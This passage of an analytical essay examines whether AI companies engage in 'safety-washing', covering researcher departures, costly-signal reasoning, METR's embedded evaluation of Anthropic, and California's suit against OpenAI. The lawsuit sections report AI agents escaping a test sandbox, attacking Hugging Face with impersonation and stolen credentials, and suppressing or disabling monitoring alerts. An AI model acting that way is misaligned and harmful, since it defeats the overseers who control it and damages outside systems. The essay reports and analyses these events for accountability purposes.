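Even so, his resignation only partly fits the prediction. The researcher had expected true believers to expose intentional safety-washing. According to press reports, Coxon mainly complained that Anthropic and its competitors were behaving irresponsibly with a technology that could kill everyone, and a company can be reckless without hiding it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost prominent people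 over safety in recent years. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and over several years a few would probably leave in protest even if its publications were entirely accurate.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A company carefully managing its image would be unlikely to want a senior researcher to write that, so the reply is some evidence against knowing deception. It also helps critics who are concerned with misleading effect. If Anthropic has no plan, then any publication that leaves readers believing it has one has misled them, however frank its researchers are on social media.

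### The OpenAI dismissals

A month later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

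The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information with it that the company's rules forbid sharing, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell how far each account is true.

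If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator check its claims, which would be considerable evidence for the charge. If OpenAI is right, the episode is almost no evidence of whether its publications are misleading. Either way, colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders. A lack of insider complaints in 2027 will therefore be a weaker defence of OpenAI than it would have been in 2025.

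### What could lower the probability

The charge becomes refutable when the critic decides in advance what would count against it. As an example with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a company is safety-washing, and considers two things the company might do.

| What the reader sees | Probability if the company is safety-washing | Probability if it isn't | The reader's suspicion afterwards |
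|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed framework | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A costly act, such as a long delay to a profitable model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| No costly act | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or safety-washing. Publishing a safety framework doesn't change the odds, because both kinds of company are equally likely to publish one. Suppose also that a sincere company has a 40 percent chance of making a particular sacrifice for safety, and a safety-washing company has a 10 percent chance. If the company makes the sacrifice, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and the probability that it is safety-washing falls from 50 to 20 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises to 60 percent.

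These results have to balance. Before the reader knows what the company will do, the chance of the costly act is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 25 percent. A quarter of the time suspicion will fall to 20 percent, and three quarters of the time it will rise to 60. The weighted average is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60, which is 50, the figure the reader started with. In general, if *W* is the charge and *A* is the act,

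P(*W*) = P(*A*) × P(*W* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*W* given not *A*).

If seeing the act would raise the reader's suspicion, then not seeing it must lower it, and vice versa, because the reader's current suspicion is a weighted average of what it would be in each case. So if neither outcome could lower the probability that the charge is true, neither could raise it.

This makes the defenders' complaint about absorbed evidence precise. Suppose a critic is 50 percent sure that a company is safety-washing and thinks there is a 75 percent chance it will publish a detailed framework. If seeing the framework would make the critic 60 percent sure, then to be consistent, the critic must drop to 20 percent if none appears, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. A critic who would find silence equally suspicious should stay at 50 percent when the framework is published.

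Some critics do say what would change their minds. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, named a long and costly pause. The post that called Anthropic untrustworthy asked the company's employees to "pre-register" what evidence would cause them to leave. It would have been more useful if it had also said what Anthropic would have to do to change that judgment.

An older discussion of audits contains something close to such a test. An Anthropic employee had argued that no outside body could yet audit the company properly. A critic replied that Anthropic could share its models with METR before release, give it better access and let it publish its findings, but didn't know whether this would turn out well. Someone from METR added that audits were limited more by companies' willingness to give access than by METR's capacity. METR also worried that it might "accidentally safety-wash" by letting people think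 it officially oversaw all the companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

### Signals that cost something

The act in the example is evidence against the charge because a safety-washing company would seldom do it. Scholars of bargaining and diplomacy call such an act a costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI. It dealt mostly with how governments can show each other what they intend, but it also discussed companies. It distinguished four kinds of signal by how they burden the sender. The examples below are new.

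| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It commits itself in public and suffers if it backs out | Sign a contract that lets an auditor publish a failed test |
| Sunk costs | It pays at the start and can't get the money back | Build a secure testing laboratory |
| Installment costs | It goes on paying in the future | Admit inspectors every month for five years |
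| Reducible costs | It pays at the start but may recover the money, depending on what it does later | Develop models whose reasoning people can follow, which may eventually attract customers |

A signal helps people tell careful companies from careless ones only if a careless company has more to lose by sending it. A television campaign about responsible AI doesn't help, however expensive it is, because it costs both kinds of company the same. An inspection is more useful because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it.

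One case in the CSET report was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a rival released something similar. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue Anthropic risked losing as an installment cost and thought it made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor. In March 2024, a few months after the report appeared, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account advanced the frontier. The delay was good evidence about Anthropic at the time, but little evidence of what the company would do after the delay ended.

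Costs that outsiders can't see make poor signals too. Cotra mentions that in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Slowing it down may have been expensive, but readers had only the companies' word for how much they slowed down and couldn't know what it cost them.

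### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR is a better test, because outsiders can see some of the results. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions with everyone else.

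According to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined beforehand, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Mark Neely, a former lawyer who advises companies on technology, points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into each category.

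In CSET's terms, the office space is a trivial sunk cost. Giving up the veto ties Anthropic's hands, because the company can no longer suppress a report without breaking a public promise. Continued access is an installment cost, because each new report might embarrass the company. Some of the cost is also reducible, since Anthropic may win the confidence of officials and business customers, and METR's staff may find problems that Anthropic would otherwise have paid someone else to find.

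Access alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. If companies of every sort will grant such access, granting it is weak evidence about any of them. The stronger evidence is that METR staff now work inside Anthropic and can publish without its approval, though even that depends on what they do there. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

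### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges had criticised the arrangement before anybody published its terms. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens (the units companies use to charge for their models), which Gyges valued at millions of dollars. Gyges also traced some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to a charitable funder whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges conceded that one link in this chain was a guess.

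METR had about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. No law requires Anthropic to give METR access, so Gyges thought METR would know that Anthropic could end that access if METR was uncooperative.

The point about numbers still holds. METR's first large study under the new access had enough staff to study one question seriously, but not to supervise a company. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of work for one person. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

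The suspicion that METR would be too friendly has held up less well. METR had already faulted one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, and it published its disagreement with the August report two weeks before the company's shares began trading. A company that wanted an evaluator only for show would have had good reason to avoid that second review, or at least to delay it. (METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up may have pleased investors.)

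A company could answer Gyges's criticism with evidence, even though Gyges treated an offer of scrutiny as a sign of bad faith. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, and thought Anthropic should have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. If METR and Anthropic took these steps, which they could, and Gyges still called the arrangement a fig leaf, the defenders' complaint would be fair.

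### What the redactions cost

The evidence in Anthropic's favour would be stronger if the company had redacted less of METR's study of research speed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. By comparison, the four-company report from the spring had no important redactions except those METR marked.

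The redaction rules are also less settled than the October announcement suggests. Neely describes a right to redact only in predefined categories. METR states in its November study that Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information", which is a much broader power. Timing may explain the difference, since METR began the study in August, before the company announced the new terms. Later reports should show which rule applies.

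On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the study and asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was too sensitive to share even with the committee (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

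That concession matters because the agreement asks the public to trust METR in place of Anthropic. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity before the November reports, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or was too friendly to the company. In the study of research speed, readers can check some of METR's reasoning, but not the redacted evidence that METR found more informative. The reasoning they can check includes an estimate, based on one index of capability, that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR reported that other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

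On the invented scale above, the agreement's likelihood ratio would probably fall between the framework's 1 and the costly act's 0.25. If it were 0.5, a reader who started with a 50 percent estimate of safety-washing would lower it to 33 percent. A safety-washing company might well accept evaluators if it expected to redact damaging findings, but it would be less likely to let them publish a disagreement with its risk report just before selling shares. The ratio would fall further if METR publicly called a redaction unjustified and Anthropic then restored the missing passage.

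## What happens when regulators and courts take up the accusation?

A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its managers testify under oath, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging partly that it misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. His allegations are untested. Safety-washing is not an offence in itself, so Bonta relied on consumer protection law, which lets a court decide whether a statement was misleading without first deciding whether the company was sincere.

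### From an accusation to a case

Someone who wants to show that a company deceived its customers has to establish

- what the company said;
- whether it was likely to mislead the people who heard it;
- whether it mattered to them;
- what the facts were.

A case against Uber shows how this works. In 2014, after reports that its staff had looked up riders' journeys, Uber announced that it prohibited this and closely monitored access to the records. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Uber had stopped using its automated monitoring system within a year. Riders would naturally have taken the announcement to mean that the monitoring was continuing, and they had good reason to care. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone at Uber had planned to stop. Uber settled and agreed to 20 years of outside audits.

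The FTC set out the federal test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company intended to mislead, or find anyone who believed the statement.

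California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The state can prove that a practice is fraudulent without proving intent, because it has to show only that the practice was likely to deceive the public. When setting the penalty, however, the judge considers whether the company acted wilfully. Private plaintiffs can also sue under this law, but only if they have lost money or property.

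Both laws therefore fit the accusation that a publication misleads people better than they fit the other accusations that critics call safety-washing. A regulator who finds proof that the company knowingly deceived people will certainly use it, but can win without it.

### Is a safety framework advertising?

A company might argue that consumer law doesn't apply to its safety framework because few people read one before they subscribe to a chatbot. Nike made a similar argument about its statements on factory conditions. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of mistreating workers in Asia, and the company replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the replies were false. Nike answered that it was taking part in a public debate, where the US Constitution protects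 speakers even when they are wrong.

The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Nike in 2002. It treated Nike's replies as commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. Nike settled the next year, before anyone had determined whether the claims were true.

If courts follow that reasoning, a company's account of how it tests its models could count as commercial speech even if it appears in a policy document. The Constitution protects attempts to persuade the government much more strongly than commercial speech, so a company that misleads only legislators faces less risk under consumer law.

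### OpenAI's assurances about testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's earlier assurances about its safeguards had misled its customers and the public.

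| What OpenAI told the public, as the state describes it | What the state says happened |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public models while training and experimenting |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
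| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent models from breaking out and doing damage | It carried on testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and lost control of agents more than 80 times |

These assurances come from several years of public statements. One publication at issue is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report, says the state accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for. Bonta also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. If he is right about the framework, his complaint concerns the same kind of gap between publication and conduct that watchdogs such as the Midas Project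 look for, but a judge would decide what the framework's wording means.

"Strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's paraphrase of OpenAI's assurance, and a court will have to start from what OpenAI wrote. A statement that OpenAI runs dangerous tests in isolated environments describes a precaution and could be accurate even if the isolation later failed, but a statement that staff watch every test as it happens would be false if nobody was watching.

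A court would then ask how readers understood the assurance. Most people would probably not expect a sandbox to be unbreakable, but they would expect the company to notice within hours if hundreds of agents left it. OpenAI could reply that it had warned the public about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, but Bonta cites those warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew the danger. The warnings are also a weak defence because a reader who hears that a model is dangerous has more reason to rely on an assurance that it is under control.

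The state may find it harder to show that the assurance mattered to the people who read it. This is easier to argue for OpenAI's business customers, who might have chosen another supplier or been slower to connect their systems to OpenAI's models. But the attack hit website owners who buy nothing from OpenAI, and they could at most have strengthened their sites' defences.

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, and the evidence of which it did is in the company's records. If OpenAI missed the signs, its oversight didn't work, and the assurance could mislead readers without anyone lying. If staff saw the signs and the company left the assurance in place, Bonta would have evidence of knowing deception. He accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards, but he doesn't need to prove knowledge to show that its statements were misleading.

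The removal of safeguards is less damning than it may sound. Testers often switch off a model's refusals to find out the worst it could do, because a test with the refusals on might miss a dangerous ability. But the sandbox and monitoring then matter more, since nothing else protects outsiders during the test.

### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents.

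Leaving out the rest isn't automatically deceptive. Under California law, the state generally has to show that a company had a duty to disclose the missing fact, or that the omission made something else it said misleading. If OpenAI presented the 27 cases as examples, readers had no reason to think the list was complete. But if it implied that they were all the serious cases, it matters what the others were. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone.

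Bonta also relies on OpenAI's publications since the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These admissions support the state's claim that the danger continues, but they are weaker evidence that the earlier assurances were misleading, because OpenAI may not have known these things when it made them.

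The state has had trouble getting more. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, but according to Bonta, the company has sent only a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Other states had begun asking earlier. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, requests all materials on OpenAI's internal investigations of the intrusion and on its public statements about it. Drafts of those statements would be among the best evidence, since they might show what OpenAI knew and decided not to say.

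In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) argues that if OpenAI really has obstructed the investigation, it is hard to believe its public posts about the importance of transparency are in good faith. Obstruction would make those posts look worse, but lawyers for an honest company also resist broad subpoenas, especially when the documents describe security weaknesses that another attacker could use.

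### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since the attack. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI said that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

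The point about other laboratories is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, since Anthropic has also reported escapes. But it is a poor answer to the charge of deception, because if no laboratory can reliably contain its agents, an assurance of strict control is less likely to be true. The improvements since July don't answer that charge either, though they may affect what a judge orders OpenAI to do.

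### Could California win without proving that OpenAI misled anyone?

Bonta's case rests on more than OpenAI's publications. He also argues that unsafe testing is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of the whole community. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety.

According to Vinyas, even the part of the case about fraudulent acts covers not only statements but also the agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to get into other people's systems. A judge could therefore find that OpenAI committed fraudulent acts without finding that any safety publication was misleading. Critics who want to cite the outcome as proof of safety-washing will have to check which claims succeeded.

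The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also asks for $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company, for every violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one misleading sentence as one violation, the defendants would owe $5,000 between them. If it counted a violation for each of 200,000 Californians who read the sentence, they would owe $1 billion. Judges have a lot of discretion. In a California case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million, at $1,250 for each violation.

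One person who replied to Vinyas thought the case would move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before the trial.

### The suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October, a month before California sued, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of deception about ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents, about a harmful product. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and has given dangerous medical advice.

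Most of these claims concern what a chatbot says to its users, so the states can compare a statement about the product with records of conversations. That is usually easier than finding out what happened inside a laboratory. An age rating of 12+ or 13+, for example, is a fairly definite claim to parents about whether an app is suitable for a child.

The states also describe a wider façade of safety, which includes OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. The pledge is easier to test than most statements in a strategy document because it gives a figure, though only OpenAI's records would show how much computing power it used for this research. It would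 be harder to prove that the pledge mattered to someone deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

The states also cite the July attack, but mostly for what it implies about the reliability of OpenAI's products. Iowa adds a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that the teen version has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and explicit content, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that ChatGPT is as safe as OpenAI told parents. The states' allegations are also untested.

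In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms, which ended a trial. The states may never get a ruling on whether Meta's statements were misleading, because a settlement can change a company's conduct but usually leaves that question open.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Federal officials have so far not publicly accused anyone of deception over the safety of frontier AI. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating whether the companies' technology could put consumers at risk. The FTC can use subpoenas and similar legal demands to obtain documents in such an inquiry. It can also close an investigation without accusing anyone, so the confirmation alone is very weak evidence of safety-washing.

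The FTC had opened the inquiry in the summer, so a company that received questions then could have known about it before signing the White House accord. That timing is consistent with critics' view that the companies signed to soften the inquiry.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 fits the charge of safety-washing more closely than any general ban on deception. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, from making such a statement about whether they are following their own published frameworks.

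The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The developer's model must contribute to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. False claims about a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers would therefore fall outside the definition.

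A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that a sandbox is secure, but has never asked anyone to test it, might meet only the first condition.

| | Federal ban on deception | California's Unfair Competition Law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Among other things, practices likely to deceive the public | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with a framework |
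| Does intent matter? | Not for liability | Not for liability, but it can affect the penalty | Yes, because statements that are both sincere and reasonable are exempt |
| Who can enforce it | The FTC | The attorney general, local prosecutors, and people who have lost money or property | The attorney general |
| Highest penalty | Usually none for a first offence | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

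SB 53 seems to cover the accusation that OpenAI didn't do the monitoring its framework calls for, since the law also penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. But the caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, and Vinyas's list of the alleged violations doesn't include SB 53 either.

Bonta may have had practical reasons for using the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, OpenAI can't escape liability just by showing that it was sincere and reasonable. That law also covers statements made before 2026, and Bonta doesn't have to show that anyone risked a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes. Its lower penalty may matter little if the court counts many violations. The absence of an SB 53 claim is therefore not a sign that OpenAI complied with that law.

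SB 53 also has gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI itself asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

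Watchdogs have already used SB 53, California's AI safety law, to put pressure on OpenAI. The Midas Project accused the company in February over GPT-5.3-Codex and again in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the September complaint, which says OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for the danger of losing control. Only the attorney general can take such an accusation to court under SB 53.

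### Does liability reward vague documents?

A court can check a claim such as "We monitor every test around the clock". Pusateri's statement in response to the lawsuit, "We take misalignment seriously", is close to what lawyers call puffery, praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. Most strategy documents contain far more statements like Pusateri's than checkable claims, along with opinions and forecasts.

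Opinions and forecasts can still expose a company to legal claims. An executive who calls a model safe while believing that it isn't has misrepresented their own opinion. A company that calls its safeguards "robust" may also imply that it has tested them. Promises are harder to challenge, because a promise that the company meant to keep was not false when it was made. A prosecutor who treats a broken promise as a deception will often need evidence that the company never intended to keep it, even under laws that don't generally require proof of intent.

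A company can remove much of its legal risk by changing "will" to "may" in a safety publication. Its conduct could stay the same, and readers would know less about what to expect.

Companies have already loosened some of their promises, but the timing makes it hard to attribute this to fear of lawsuits. Before California's governor signed SB 53, xAI had weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. Soon after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change before the signing. Better evidence would come from comparing how often developers covered by the law and developers elsewhere changed "will" to "may" in their frameworks, before and after January 2026.

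The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows at least that loose wording is useful to a company accused of breaking the law. A judge might not accept OpenAI's defence that its framework was ambiguous, but OpenAI could not have used that defence if the framework had been clear.

Being open about danger can also expose companies to legal risk. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups write that the companies "have been frank" about the danger, rather than beginning with an accusation that they hid it. They quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They argue that companies that know this and cannot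 reliably control their systems must be stopped.

A lawyer who has read both this complaint and Bonta's might advise an AI company to publish fewer reassurances and fewer warnings. SB 53 limits how far large developers can follow that advice, because it requires them to publish a framework and describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They still have considerable freedom over how precise those descriptions are.
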